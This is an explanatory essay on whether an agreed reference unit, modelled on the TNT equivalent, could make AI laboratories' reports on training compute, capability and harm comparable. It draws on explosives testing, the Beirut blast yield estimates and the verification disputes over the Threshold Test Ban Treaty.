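# Would a fixed reference unit, like the TNT equivalent, make AI laboratories' reports comparable?

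## What is a TNT equivalent, and what would its counterpart in AI measure?

A TNT equivalent is the mass of trinitrotoluene (TNT), a common military explosive, that would release the same energy as a given explosion or match it in a chosen effect. Engineers use it to compare explosives that differ in chemistry, and regulators use it to limit how much explosive a site may store. Military planners give the explosive power of nuclear weapons in kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT) and megatons (millions of tons). The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima in 1945 released about 15 kilotons. Cooper's *Comments on TNT Equivalence* (1994) suggests that the trade began comparing explosives with TNT because there was no commonly understood way to specify how an explosive behaves.

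AI laboratories, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build the most advanced AI models, have a similar difficulty. Their reports describe how much computation went into a model, what the model can do, and what harm it has caused or might cause. The reports do not always use the same terms, so a reader comparing two of them often cannot tell which model is larger or more dangerous. A reference unit, an agreed and fixed amount of something used to measure other things of its kind, might help. How much it would help depends on what the TNT equivalent does for explosives, and it does less than its name suggests.

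### The unit is an agreement

One ton of TNT equals 4.184 billion joules of energy. A footnote in the *Guide for the Use of the International System of Units (SI)*, published by the US standards agency NIST, calls this a "Defined (not measured) value". It is based on the calorie, not on any experiment with TNT. The ton is metric (1,000 kilograms), so a gram of TNT counts as 4,184 joules. NIST sets the thermochemical calorie at exactly 4.184 joules, so that gram equals exactly 1,000 calories.

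Published values for the energy of one gram of real TNT range from 2,673 to 6,702 joules. Part of the spread comes from the size and setting of the explosion. TNT is rich in carbon, and a detonation leaves some of it unburnt. When a small charge goes off in the open, the gases expand and cool before the leftover carbon can burn. In a very large explosion, the fireball may stay hot enough for some of that carbon to burn in the surrounding air, which adds energy. Exploding 15,000 tons of actual TNT might therefore release about 8 × 10¹³ joules, or about 19 kilotons by the official unit, which defines 15 kilotons as 6.3 × 10¹³ joules.

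Because the number is fixed by agreement, differences between measurements of TNT's energy don't affect the unit. If a kiloton meant whatever a thousand tons of TNT had released in the latest experiment, each new measurement would change the stated size of every bomb on record. Across the published range, a 15-kiloton weapon could have released anything from 4 × 10¹³ to 10 × 10¹³ joules. With the defined value, anyone can convert kilotons to a single figure in joules without knowing any chemistry.

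Everyone does have to agree on the unit's size, though. Energy statisticians use a similar unit, the tonne of oil equivalent, because crude oils differ in how much heat they give. The International Energy Agency sets it at 41.868 gigajoules, but some publications use 44.769, about 7 percent more. Two statisticians who each report "one million tonnes of oil equivalent" can therefore mean different amounts of energy, even if neither made a measurement error.

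### The conversion factor is a measurement

The word "equivalent" also refers to a conversion factor, the number of kilograms of TNT that match one kilogram of another explosive. Someone has to measure this factor or calculate it from measured properties, so a committee can't set it by decree. Cooper describes the general method, which is to set off the explosive, record an effect, and find the weight of TNT that would produce the same effect. In an air blast test, for example, gauges record the pressure at known distances from the charge. The TNT equivalent is the weight of TNT that would give the same peak pressure at the same distance.

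A worked case comes from Maienschein (2002), in *Estimating Equivalency of Explosives Through a Thermochemical Approach*, which calculates the factors with a computer code for the chemistry of detonation. For peak pressure the formula is

conversion factor = detonation energy per gram of the explosive ÷ detonation energy per gram of TNT

For PETN, an explosive common in detonators, the code gives 10.574 kilojoules per cubic centimetre at a density of 1.778 grams per cubic centimetre. Dividing by the density gives 5.95 kilojoules per gram, and the same calculation for TNT gives 4.48. The factor is 5.95 ÷ 4.48, or 1.33, so 100 kilograms of PETN count as 133 kilograms of TNT.

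That sum divides by 4.48 kilojoules per gram, a calculated value for real TNT, rather than the 4.184 in the definition. Using the defined value would give a factor of 1.42. A "TNT equivalent" for PETN may therefore be relative to either the substance or the unit, and the two answers differ by about 7 percent. This ambiguity does not arise for nuclear weapons, because their yield is an amount of energy, and dividing it by 4.184 × 10¹² joules gives kilotons.

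The choice of TNT as the reference matters much less than how other explosives are measured against it. Maienschein points out that PETN could serve just as well, with its own properties in the denominator. TNT would then have a factor of about 0.75, and PETN would still be a third stronger than TNT. Errors can arise in the factor, which for many explosives depends on the test used.

### From energy to damage

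Most people care about the energy of an explosion because they want to know what the explosion will do. The energy is only the first step, producing a blast that then causes damage.

At the first step, energy becomes blast, the wave of pressure that spreads from the explosion. With a conventional explosive, nearly all the energy becomes blast. A nuclear weapon is so much hotter that a large share leaves as light and heat. *General Principles of Nuclear Explosions*, a chapter on how such weapons work, gives the rule of thumb that when a fission bomb (one that splits heavy atoms) explodes in the air below about 40,000 feet, half of its energy produces the blast wave and 35 percent becomes heat radiation. A 20-kiloton fission bomb therefore makes roughly the same blast as 10 kilotons of TNT. The 20-kiloton figure is correct for energy, but a reader who took it as a measure of blast would overestimate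 the blast by a factor of two.

Damage, the last link, does not grow in proportion to energy either. An explosion spreads through a volume, which grows with the cube of the distance, while a city covers an area, which grows only with the square. Analysts therefore often use equivalent megatons, the yield in megatons raised to the power of two-thirds. In an example from *The Energy from a Nuclear Weapon*, an explainer on the Atomic Archive website, one 1-megaton bomb destroys 80 square miles, while eight 125-kiloton bombs with the same total energy destroy 160. Grisaro, Edri and Rigby (2020) note that, near the charge, the load on a structural component depends on its properties and dimensions, its distance from the charge, and the composition of the explosive.

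### The corresponding chain in AI

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers through an enormous amount of arithmetic. The usual unit for measuring this arithmetic is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. FLOP here is a count of operations, not a speed. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it.

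Training has more than one stage, and both pretraining and reinforcement learning use compute. In pretraining, which comes first, the model predicts how a passage of text continues, and the training program adjusts the model's numbers to make the right continuation more likely. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, the model attempts tasks and the program rewards outputs that score well, such as computer code that passes its checks.

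A finished model's capability is what it can do. Developers estimate it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or came close to causing it, and its severity is how bad the harm was, regardless of how likely it was. A threshold is a level of compute, capability or harm at which a law or company policy requires action, and some laws already state compute thresholds in FLOP.

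Side by side, the two chains look like this:

| | Explosives | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Energy, in joules or tons of TNT | Training compute, in FLOP |
| What alters the next step | Type of explosive, altitude, casing | Training methods, data |
| Middle | Blast, as pressure at a distance | Capability, as results on benchmarks |
| What alters the next step | Distance, shape and strength of the target | Who uses the model, for what, and with what safeguards |
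| End | Damage | Harm |

The analogy is a hypothesis, and there are reasons to doubt it. A joule from TNT is equal to a joule from uranium, and we can use physics to predict much about where the energy from each will go. The link between a FLOP and a capability is weaker. Developers keep finding methods that reach the same benchmark results with fewer operations, so the capability that a given amount of compute produces changes from year to year. Whether that capability leads to harm depends on how people use it. For example, people can use the same skill at finding software flaws to fix them or to break into systems.

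It is also unclear which link in the chain from compute to harm an AI unit should measure. The ton of TNT measures energy, the first link in its own chain, where the physics is simplest, and users estimate the later effects from it. A unit of compute would also measure the first link. A unit of capability or harm would be closer to what regulators worry about, but harder to define. Pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting text it has not seen, falls between compute and capability, and reflects both the amount of compute and how well the developer used it.

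### Four tests of comparability

Two figures reported in the same unit are comparable only if they also pass four tests.

A shared unit makes reports comparable only if they measure the same quantity. Maienschein lists many experimental bases for TNT equivalence and warns that anyone who states a value must define its context. Even the yield of a nuclear weapon depends on a convention about what to count. *General Principles of Nuclear Explosions* explains that the yield excludes the radiation that the debris gives off later, about a tenth of the total fission energy. AI laboratories need similar conventions. If one laboratory counts only pretraining and another also counts reinforcement learning, both can report "training compute" in FLOP but mean different things.

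They also have to follow the same procedure. A conference abstract, *TNT Equivalency Testing for Energetic Materials*, reports "surprisingly little standardization" in TNT testing, even though the methods tend to be fairly similar. Testers also need different things from a test. *TNT Equivalency of Energetic Materials* (Collet, Jaansalu and colleagues, 2020) observes that scientific work needs accurate values, while safety work needs conservative but reasonable ones. An AI developer faces the same choice when it tests a model against a threshold. A cautious tester gives the model every aid and many attempts, to find the most it could do. Someone interested in ordinary use might allow one attempt, so the two scores would not be comparable even on the same benchmark.

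The conversion factor has to hold across cases and sizes. ANFO, a mixture of ammonium nitrate and fuel oil that quarries use in large amounts, has a standard factor of 0.82. But Farrimond et al. (2023) found so little published data on small charges in free air that they could not say definitively whether the factor is the same at every scale. The same worry applies to a factor that corrects training compute for better methods, since researchers may derive it from small models and then apply it to models thousands of times larger.

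Finally, outsiders have to be able to check the result. Explosions are fairly good in this respect, because they leave traces that their makers do not control. In 1950 the British physicist G. I. Taylor published an estimate of the energy of the first nuclear test, which the United States had carried out in New Mexico five years earlier, using photographs of the fireball. The method needs only the fireball's radius *R* at a time *t* after the detonation and the density of the air, *ρ*:

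*E* ≈ *ρR*⁵ / *t*²

With a radius of 140 metres at 0.025 seconds, and air at 1 kilogram per cubic metre, the energy comes to about 8.6 × 10¹³ joules, or 21 kilotons, compared with the official figure of 20. A laboratory trains its models in data centres it owns or rents, and it keeps the logs. Unless the laboratory grants access, an outsider who doubts its figure for training compute has to estimate one from public information about the model, the chips and how long they ran.

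## How well does the TNT convention work for explosives?

The TNT convention works well for estimating the distance at which an explosion's blast will have a given strength. It is much less reliable for other purposes, because the conversion factor depends on which effect an engineer chooses to match.

### Five tests

When an explosive detonates, a shock wave runs through it and turns it into hot gas within a very thin zone. The pressure in that zone, the detonation pressure, determines how well the explosive shatters whatever it touches. The gas then expands and pushes on its surroundings. Some explosives then keep burning as the gas mixes with air. Cooper compares five common tests, which do not all respond to the same part of this sequence.

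In the sand crush test, the tester fires 0.4 grams of explosive in a small metal cap inside 200 grams of coarse sand, then weighs the sand crushed finely enough to pass through a sieve. The crushing should depend on the detonation pressure, which depends on how densely the explosive is packed, but the procedure neither fixes nor records that density. The cap also absorbs some of the energy, and it absorbs more from a stronger explosive.

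In the lead block test, also called the Trauzl test, about 10 grams of explosive go off in a hole bored into a block of lead. The tester measures how much the hole grows and compares this with the result for TNT. Lead flows under a strong shock, so the growth should also increase with the detonation pressure, but again nobody records the explosive's density.

The ballistic mortar is a heavy steel chamber that hangs like a pendulum. An explosion inside it drives a projectile into a bank of sand, and the mortar swings back. The tester finds how much explosive it takes to swing the mortar as high as 10 grams of TNT would. This mostly measures the push of the expanding gas. If the explosive contains aluminium, some of the metal burns only after the projectile has left, too late to move the mortar.

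In the plate dent test, the tester detonates a cylinder of explosive on a thick steel plate and divides the depth of the dent by the depth TNT makes. Laboratories usually report the explosive's density along with the dent, and the dent's depth correlates closely with the detonation pressure. Cooper considers the test a sound way to measure that pressure but calls it superfluous as a test of TNT equivalence, since anyone who knows the density and the speed of the detonation can calculate the same pressure.

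The air blast test, which uses pressure gauges at known distances, comes closest to measuring what a safety engineer wants to know, but the standard version uses charges in steel cases about as heavy as the explosive. By Cooper's estimate, a gram of TNT has about 1,160 calories available to do work. Roughly 500 of them go into heating the case, breaking it and throwing the fragments, which leaves about 57 percent of the energy for the blast. Witty (2023), in *The Sensitivities of Blast Parameters in Predicting TNT Equivalence from Experimental Data*, gives a US military formula that yields 60 percent for such a charge. Explosives with a higher detonation pressure lose a larger share of their energy to the case, so the loss does not cancel out in the comparison with TNT.

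The conversion factor for nitroguanidine, an ingredient of gun propellants, depends on the test. It is 1.01 in the lead block test, and 1.04 and 0.95 in two others. The differences are small, but they leave open whether nitroguanidine is stronger or weaker than TNT. More careful testing would not settle this, because the tests measure different things.

Explosives that contain aluminium have a much wider spread of factors. For Tritonal, a mixture of TNT and aluminium powder, Maienschein calculates a factor of 2.22 if all the aluminium reacts in time to strengthen the blast, and 0.73 if none of it does. For PBXN-109, another aluminized explosive, the same calculation gives 1.59 and 0.86. In *How to Determine TNT Equivalency for Energetic Materials and Munitions?*, Collet and van der Voort (2018) looked for the right value for PBXN-109 and found many different ones.

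### Scaled distance

Most people and buildings that need protection are some way from the explosive, so air blast is usually the effect that matters. To use test results for it, engineers need a way to compare charges of different sizes. They use a law that Hopkinson and Cranz found independently, in 1915 and 1926. It states that two charges of the same explosive and the same shape produce the same peak pressure at the same scaled distance,

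*Z* = *R* / *W*^(1/3)

where *R* is the distance from the charge and *W* is its mass.

The law uses a cube root because mass grows with volume. Doubling every dimension of a charge multiplies its mass by eight, and doubles both the distance at which a given peak pressure occurs and the duration of the wave there. For example, the peak pressure that 1 kilogram produces at 10 metres occurs at 20 metres from 8 kilograms, and *Z* is 10 in both cases. Testers can therefore fire small charges to predict what large ones will do, which saves a great deal of money.

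It also leads to a formula for the conversion factor. Suppose a mass *W*₁ of some explosive produces a certain peak pressure at distance *R*. Its scaled distance is

*Z*₁ = *R* / *W*₁^(1/3)

Published curves for TNT give the scaled distance *Z*₂ at which TNT produces that same pressure. The mass of TNT that would do so at distance *R* is therefore the *W*₂ for which

*Z*₂ = *R* / *W*₂^(1/3)

Dividing the first equation by the second removes *R*, and cubing both sides gives

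conversion factor = *W*₂ / *W*₁ = (*Z*₁ / *Z*₂)³

Swisdak and Sadwin, in *Airblast Equivalent Weight and Yield Determinations Based on Measurements of Energy*, describe the conventional method for peak pressure, which is to cube the ratio of the scaled distances at which the explosive and TNT produce the same pressure. If the explosive produces it at 5.5 and TNT at 5.0, the factor is 1.1³, or 1.33, so an explosive whose blast reaches 10 percent farther than TNT's counts as a third stronger.

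### Why there is no single factor

The formula would give one number for each explosive if its pressure curve had the same shape as TNT's, but the shapes usually differ. As a blast wave moves outward, its peak pressure falls, the wave gets longer, and the parts behind the front gradually catch up with it. How fast the peak falls depends on the shape of the wave behind it, so waves that start with different shapes weaken at different rates. The explosive that produces the higher peak at 10 metres may no longer do so at 50. In data that Cooper plots for five explosives, the factor varies with distance by as much as 25 percent.

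The factor also depends on which property of the wave the engineer matches. The most important are the peak pressure and the impulse, which is the pressure added up over the time it lasts. Which of these does the damage depends on the target. According to a US design manual quoted in *Methodology for Determining Impulse and Quasi-Static Pressure Loading* (Rodriguez, 2022), engineers may design for impulse alone only if the blast is short compared with the time the structure takes to respond, as it would be for a heavy wall that bends slowly. If the structure responds quickly, they have to consider how the pressure changes over time.

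Swisdak and Sadwin work through an example in which one explosion, measured at one distance, has different TNT equivalents depending on what is measured. In it, 500 pounds of an unknown material explode 90 feet from a gauge, and the shock arrives after 40 milliseconds. It would take 718 pounds of TNT to produce the same arrival time, so the factor is 1.44. The impulse is what 533 pounds of TNT would produce, a factor of 1.07. The duration of the pressure does not yield a single factor, because more than one weight of TNT would match it.

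Real explosives behave in a similar way. C-4, a plastic explosive, has been a favourite of testers, and its published factors cover a wide range:

| What is compared with TNT | Factor for C-4 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Plate dent | 1.15 | Maienschein |
| Sand crush | 1.16 | Maienschein |
| Ballistic mortar | 1.30 | Maienschein |
| Heat of explosion | 1.47 | Maienschein |
| Air blast at 120 kilopascals, by peak pressure | 1.3 | Witty |
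| Air blast at 120 kilopascals, by impulse | 1.5 | Witty |
| Air blast at 275 kilopascals, by peak pressure | about 1.35 | Witty |
| Air blast at 275 kilopascals, by impulse | 0.96 | Witty |

The plate dent and sand crush results nearly agree, as they should if both follow the detonation pressure. The air blast results are harder to reduce to a single number because they change with distance from the charge. Measured by impulse, C-4 is slightly weaker than TNT where the blast pressure is 275 kilopascals (normal air pressure is about 100), but 50% stronger farther out, where the blast pressure is 120 kilopascals.

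This causes trouble for test sites, where a customer may order a blast equal to 100 kilograms of TNT without specifying whether to match its pressure or its impulse. Using the factors in an international standard, Witty calculates that the site would need 82 kilograms of PE4, a British plastic explosive, to match the pressure and 93 to match the impulse. If the site uses the average of 87, the blast should produce too much pressure and too little impulse.

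The TNT factor for propane can depend even more on which property of the blast wave is used. Dewey (2020), in *Studies of the TNT equivalence of propane, propane/oxygen, and ANFO*, calculated factors from several properties. The choice made little difference for ANFO, the quarry explosive, or for propane already mixed with pure oxygen. For propane that had spread out and mixed with air before detonating, the factors varied widely, and those based on impulse were much larger than those based on peak values. This is probably because a cloud of gas is far bigger than a solid charge with the same energy, so its blast starts at a much lower pressure and lasts longer. It can therefore match TNT's impulse without matching its peak pressure.

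An explosive's TNT equivalent also depends on whether the blast is confined. In a sealed chamber, the relevant measure may be the pressure that remains after the first shocks have died down, which depends on all the heat released, including heat from late burning. TNT produces a lot of this pressure because it leaves so much carbon to burn. Maienschein calculates that PETN, an explosive used in detonators, has a TNT equivalent of 1.33 for peak pressure but only 0.52 for this lasting pressure.

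### The cube root shrinks the errors

With factors that vary this much, it may seem surprising that engineers trust the convention at all. Much of the explanation is in the formula for scaled distance. A safety engineer usually starts with a mass of explosive and wants to know how far away people have to be. Solving the formula for distance gives

*R* = *Z* × *W*^(1/3)

so an error in the mass affects the distance only through its cube root. If the conversion factor is 25 percent too high, the distance is too large by a factor of 1.25^(1/3), or 1.077. Cooper puts the resulting error at no worse than about 7 percent.

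Suppose a rule keeps houses at a scaled distance of 20 from a store of explosives, where scaled distance is the distance in metres divided by the cube root of the TNT equivalent in kilograms. A store that counts as 1,000 kilograms of TNT must be 200 metres from the nearest house. If the correct figure is 1,250 kilograms, the distance should be 215 metres, and a regulator can cover the 15-metre difference with a modest safety margin. Even if the correct figure is double the estimate, the required distance increases by only 26 percent.

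The cube root reduces the error less when the distance is fixed and the engineer wants to know the pressure there. Far from the charge, peak pressure is roughly inversely proportional to distance, and the error stays small. Very close in, pressure can fall almost with the cube of the distance, which cancels the effect of the cube root and leaves nearly the whole 25 percent error in the pressure.

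An investigator who estimates an explosion's size from its effects has to cube the distance, so a 10 percent error in distance becomes an error of about 33 percent in the mass of TNT.

This tolerance comes from the way a blast spreads through space, not from the choice of TNT as the reference. A reference unit for AI would have the same advantage only if the outcome people cared about depended just as weakly on the quantity the unit measured.

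### The Beirut explosion

On 4 August 2020 a fire in a warehouse in the port of Beirut set off about 2,750 tons of ammonium nitrate, a fertilizer that can detonate. With a table factor of 0.32, the calculation is short:

2,750 × 0.32 = 880 tons of TNT

Investigators could check this figure because many people were filming the fire when the explosion happened. *Preliminary yield estimation of the 2020 Beirut explosion using video footage* (Rigby, Lodge and colleagues, 2020) uses 16 videos from social media. The flash showed when the detonation began, and the picture or sound showed when the blast reached a known place. One camera 630 metres away recorded the blast after 1.276 seconds, while sound would have taken about 1.8 seconds to travel that far. A larger explosion keeps its shock wave faster than sound for longer, so an earlier arrival at a given distance indicates a larger explosion.

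The team, from the University of Sheffield, gathered 38 such arrival times and compared them with curves for TNT charges of different sizes. A charge of 500 tons gave the smallest average error. They then assumed that each distance was longer than measured and each time shorter, which gave a reasonable upper limit of 1,120 tons. These small assumed errors, mostly tens of metres and less than a tenth of a second, more than doubled the estimate. The team had first publicly estimated 1,000 to 1,500 tons, before discovering that some of the videos had lost frames when uploaded to or downloaded from social media.

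The table's 880 tons is within the Sheffield range but 76 percent above the best estimate. Stennett, Gaulter and Akhavan (2020), in *An estimate of the TNT-equivalent net explosive quantity (NEQ)*, also used arrival times from videos and got 637 tons. *Yield estimation of the 2020 Beirut explosion using open access waveform* combines seismic, acoustic and radar data and gives a range of 800 to 1,100 tons.

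Part of the difficulty is that nobody knows how much of the ammonium nitrate detonated. *Close-In Phenomenology of the Beirut Explosion* estimates the yield at 820 tons, using a factor of 0.70 and assuming that only about 40 percent detonated. The product of those two numbers is 0.28, which is close to the 0.32 in the table, but the two figures describe different events. According to the engineering consultancy Exponent, stored ammonium nitrate in earlier accidents has yielded between 0.1 and 0.4 of its weight in TNT, which for Beirut would mean 275 to 1,100 tons.

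The table's answer is a poor measure of how much explosive power was in the warehouse, but it is much better for planning how far away to keep people. Safe distance grows with the cube root of the TNT equivalent, so someone who had used the table before the accident would have drawn the danger zone about 21 percent wider than the best estimate called for (the cube root of 880 ÷ 500 is 1.21), which is an error on the safe side.

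### Choosing a value

Cooper concludes that TNT equivalence has "little practical meaning" for most of the tests used to define it. To predict how well an explosive will shatter or dent something, engineers should use its detonation pressure instead. For blast, cratering and injuries, Cooper considers TNT equivalence "certainly usable", with large but workable errors, and describes it as the only common tool engineers have.

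In a review for NATO's munitions safety centre, Collet and colleagues distinguish between accurate values for science and cautious ones for safety. They say scientists need a separate value for each effect and, where it matters, for each distance, while safety work should use standard values if possible. This makes sense because safe distance grows only with the cube root of the equivalent TNT mass. A factor that is 20 percent too high makes a storage site use a little more land, but it could easily reverse a scientist's ranking of two similar explosives. The centre's main finding was that there is still no agreement on how to determine blast effects, and so none on how to determine TNT equivalence.

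Fuchs, Covino and Baker (2018), in *A Critical Review of TNT Equivalency*, complain that published tables often omit the test used to obtain each number, so readers can't make even a rough correction for different circumstances. They also want to change the name to "Approximate Explosive Equivalence", which would imply less certainty. They object to TNT as the reference explosive because it burns incompletely, which makes its blast depend on the size of the charge and its surroundings.

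An explosive's TNT equivalent depends on the energy value used for TNT. Two American weapons laboratories calculated different equivalents for the explosive PBX-9501 when designing steel vessels to contain an explosion. Los Alamos got 1.127 and Livermore got 1.312. Rodriguez, who investigated for Los Alamos, traced the difference to the energy of TNT. Los Alamos had taken 5.90 kilojoules per gram from a design manual, while Livermore's computer code had calculated 4.35. Neither laboratory needed TNT as a reference for this job, since the vessels would hold PBX-9501 or something very like it. Rodriguez recommended that both use PBX-9501 as the reference for these vessels, though TNT would remain the reference for other facilities.

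There may also be a better quantity for matching explosives to TNT. Witty carried out more than ninety explosive tests and calculated the energy that the blast wave carried through each square metre. Factors based on this energy did not depend on the size of the charge or the distance to the gauge. They were 1.2 for PE4, 0.81 for ANFO and 25 for hydrogen. If other testers confirm the result, engineers could use one factor per explosive for blast energy, although they would still need to work out the pressure and impulse on a particular building.

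### What a nuclear yield leaves out

Nuclear weapons avoid most of these problems, since their yield needs no conversion factor. But the yield does not measure much of what makes them different from a large pile of TNT, including the dose of radiation that people nearby receive in the first minute, the strength of the electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics, and the amount of fallout, the radioactive dust that comes down afterwards. Two weapons with the same yield can differ greatly in fallout, because one that explodes at ground level draws up soil that then falls as radioactive dust over the surrounding area, while one that explodes so high that its fireball never touches the ground may produce very little local fallout.

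*Just how big was the 2020 Beirut explosion?* (2021), a news release from Livermore, reports that conditions near an explosion can also strongly affect the blast, ground shaking, crater and fallout, and can make estimates of the yield inaccurate. A treaty that limits tests to a certain number of kilotons limits their energy, but its inspectors have to infer that energy from effects that also depend on where the test took place.

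## What happened when a treaty limit was written in kilotons?

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. President Nixon and General Secretary Brezhnev signed it on 3 July 1974, and it was to take effect on 31 March 1976. Both governments said they would observe the limit, but US officials accused the Soviet Union of exceeding it for much of the next fourteen years. Although the two countries agreed on the size of a kiloton, they disagreed about the yield of a buried bomb when the only evidence came from instruments thousands of kilometres away.

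*The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the US arms control agency had recommended a limit of 75 kilotons. Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and the Americans raised this to 150 before the Soviets could reply, because the Secretary of Defense would accept nothing lower. American experts thought they could monitor any of the three limits from outside the Soviet Union.

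Both countries used the same kiloton, 10¹² calories, but nobody had defined exactly how soon a bomb must release energy for that energy to count towards the yield. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, suggests that the two countries' figures might differ slightly for this reason. The quarrel over compliance involved much larger differences, of a factor of two or more.

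### From seismic waves to kilotons

An underground explosion sends waves through the Earth, as an earthquake does. The first to arrive at a distant station are usually P waves, which are pressure waves that travel through the Earth's interior. From the first few seconds of the recording, a seismologist calculates a magnitude:

magnitude = log(*A* / *T*) + *C*

Here *A* is the size of the largest swing in the ground's motion, in nanometres, *T* is the length of one cycle in seconds, and *C* corrects for the distance to the explosion. The logarithm is to base 10, so a wave ten times as large adds one unit. Seismologists average the results from many stations and then convert the magnitude into a yield *Y*, in kilotons, with a second formula:

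magnitude = *a* + *b* × log(*Y*)

The slope *b* determines how fast the magnitude rises with yield. The constant *a* depends on the rock under the test site, so seismologists need explosions of known yield to find it. *Yields of underground nuclear explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* gives a constant of 4.48 and a slope of 0.79 for part of the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan. A 150-kiloton explosion there should therefore have a magnitude of about 6.20.

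American seismologists had no such formula for Kazakhstan when the treaty took effect. They had derived theirs from US tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The rock deep beneath Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the energy in P waves. Kazakhstan lies on old, cold rock that transmits the waves well, so the same bomb produces a larger magnitude there.

Suppose the slope is 0.8 and the difference between the sites is 0.3 magnitude units. Someone who applies the Nevada formula to a Soviet test makes an error in the logarithm of the yield of

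0.3 ÷ 0.8 = 0.375

and 10^0.375 is 2.37. A 150-kiloton test, exactly at the limit, would look like one of about 356 kilotons. The cube root that makes blast distances so forgiving is no help in this calculation. A difference of 0.3 units means that the waves are twice as large, and doubling the waves more than doubles the estimated yield.

The United States had already seen the Nevada formula overestimate the yield of one of its own bombs. In 1965 it set off an 80-kiloton explosion called Longshot on an Alaskan island, and the formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

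### How large should the correction be?

Geophysicists could correct for the difference between the sites by subtracting it from every Soviet magnitude, but without Soviet explosions of known yield, they had to estimate it indirectly. One method used surface waves, which travel along the Earth's surface and largely avoid the hot rock deep below Nevada. Among explosions with equally strong surface waves, P-wave magnitudes were 0.3 to 0.4 units higher for the Soviet sites than for Nevada. Measurements of heat flow and of other seismic waves also suggested that there was hot rock under Nevada. The estimate was still open to dispute, because an explosion can release stress already stored in the ground, which can distort the surface waves.

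When the limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force centre that monitored nuclear tests began reporting Soviet yields well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the complaint. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the yield estimates needed a site correction, but recommended one only about half as large as the seismic data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating Soviet tests.

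If the right correction was 0.35 units, using half of it would leave an error of 0.175, and a test at exactly 150 kilotons would look like one of 248 kilotons. Such caution requires only some extra land at an explosives store, but under a treaty it can make a lawful test look like a violation.

Some critics objected to making any such correction. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, complained in *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* that the Carter administration had used it to count tests of about 300 kilotons as compliant. But Longshot had shown the need for a correction a decade before the treaty took effect, so it was not invented for that purpose. The US government later increased the correction several times as more evidence came in.

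Estimates of a single test's yield could differ by more than a factor of two. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Alarming Soviet Developments* put the Soviet test of 14 September 1980 at between 320 and 640 kilotons. The seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues, using a correction of 0.35, calculated 150 kilotons. With a slope of 0.8, removing their correction raises the figure to about 410, within the magazine's range, so the correction alone could account for the disagreement. Outsiders could not check this by repeating the official calculation, because the United States kept the constants in its formula secret.

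### A factor of two

Even with the right correction, estimates vary from test to test. US officials described theirs as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning the true yield would be between half and twice the estimate 95 percent of the time. If the Soviets set off many 150-kiloton bombs, 95 percent of the estimates should fall between 75 and 300 kilotons, and about half between 118 and 190.

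In 1987 a Defense Department witness told the Senate that a test estimated at 150 kilotons might, "with 95 percent probability", have a yield as high as 300. The Office of Technology Assessment called such statements misleading because they implied that the Soviets could test at twice the 150-kiloton limit and almost certainly escape notice. A 300-kiloton test had less than about a 1 in 40 chance of appearing to be 150 kilotons or less. The chance of this happening in three such tests in a row was roughly 1 in 64,000. A government planning to cheat also had to consider that measurement error might make its 300-kiloton test look like 600.

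An error in the site correction is different, because it pushes every estimate in the same direction. If the Soviets had known that the Americans consistently underestimated their tests, they could have exceeded the limit by that amount. The half-sized correction instead made Soviet tests look too large.

Random error also creates false alarms. If a country carries out 20 tests at exactly 150 kilotons, and the estimates are accurate to a factor of two, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one will appear to be 225 kilotons or more. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had best estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method used. When analysts applied the same method to American tests, about as many had estimates above the limit. The Soviet results were within the range expected if no test had exceeded 150 kilotons.

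Seismologists can reduce random error by combining several kinds of wave. If *n* methods have independent errors and each is accurate to a factor *K*, their average is accurate to a factor of

*K*^(1/√*n*)

so three methods with a factor of 2 give a combined factor of 1.5. In Nevada, three kinds of measurement together achieved 1.33, compared with 1.45 for the best one alone. Averaging does not remove an error in the site correction, though. For that, seismologists needed the true yields of some Soviet explosions.

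### "Likely" violations

In January 1984 President Reagan told Congress that the Soviet Union had likely violated the limit. The accompanying fact sheet (Reagan Library, 1984) acknowledged that the evidence was "ambiguous" and that the government had been "unable to reach a definitive conclusion". In a press report in the CIA's files, an official counted 11 tests over the limit, one perhaps as large as 300 kilotons. The administration repeated its charge in later reports to Congress.

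Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, recalls that six government agencies split evenly on the charge in 1987, when he was the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing. The arms control agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the office of the Secretary of Defense thought a violation probable, while the State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA did not. Hafemeister says the dispute was over the value of the site correction, and that Reagan broke the tie in favour of the charge.

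Van der Vink and Paine argue that officials exploited the uncertainty to delay a complete ban on nuclear tests, which the Reagan and Bush administrations opposed. Hafemeister also considers the 1987 process politicized. All three writers are on one side of the argument, but they have some support from the other. Frank Gaffney, who had recently left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in 1988 that some officials saw advantages in discussing methods that would be useless for monitoring a complete ban, because that would hold off demands for such a ban.

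### Measurements at the test sites

The original treaty already provided for calibration by requiring each country to give the other geological data and the yields of two tests from each geologically distinct testing area. The Ford Library's 1976 fact sheet, *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, describes this exchange as the first time either country would share nuclear weapons programme data with the other. But the exchange depended on ratification, and the Senate held back partly because senators doubted that seismologists could measure Soviet yields well enough. Until June 1988, the United States therefore went without data that could have improved those measurements.

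Sharing yields would not have satisfied everyone, because the treaty gave neither side a way to check them. The Reagan administration wanted American teams to measure large Soviet tests on site with a method called CORRTEX. The team lowers an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The expanding shock wave crushes the cable, and instruments on the surface record how fast the part that still conducts gets shorter. The team can calculate the yield from the speed of the shock wave, much as G. I. Taylor did from the growth of the fireball.

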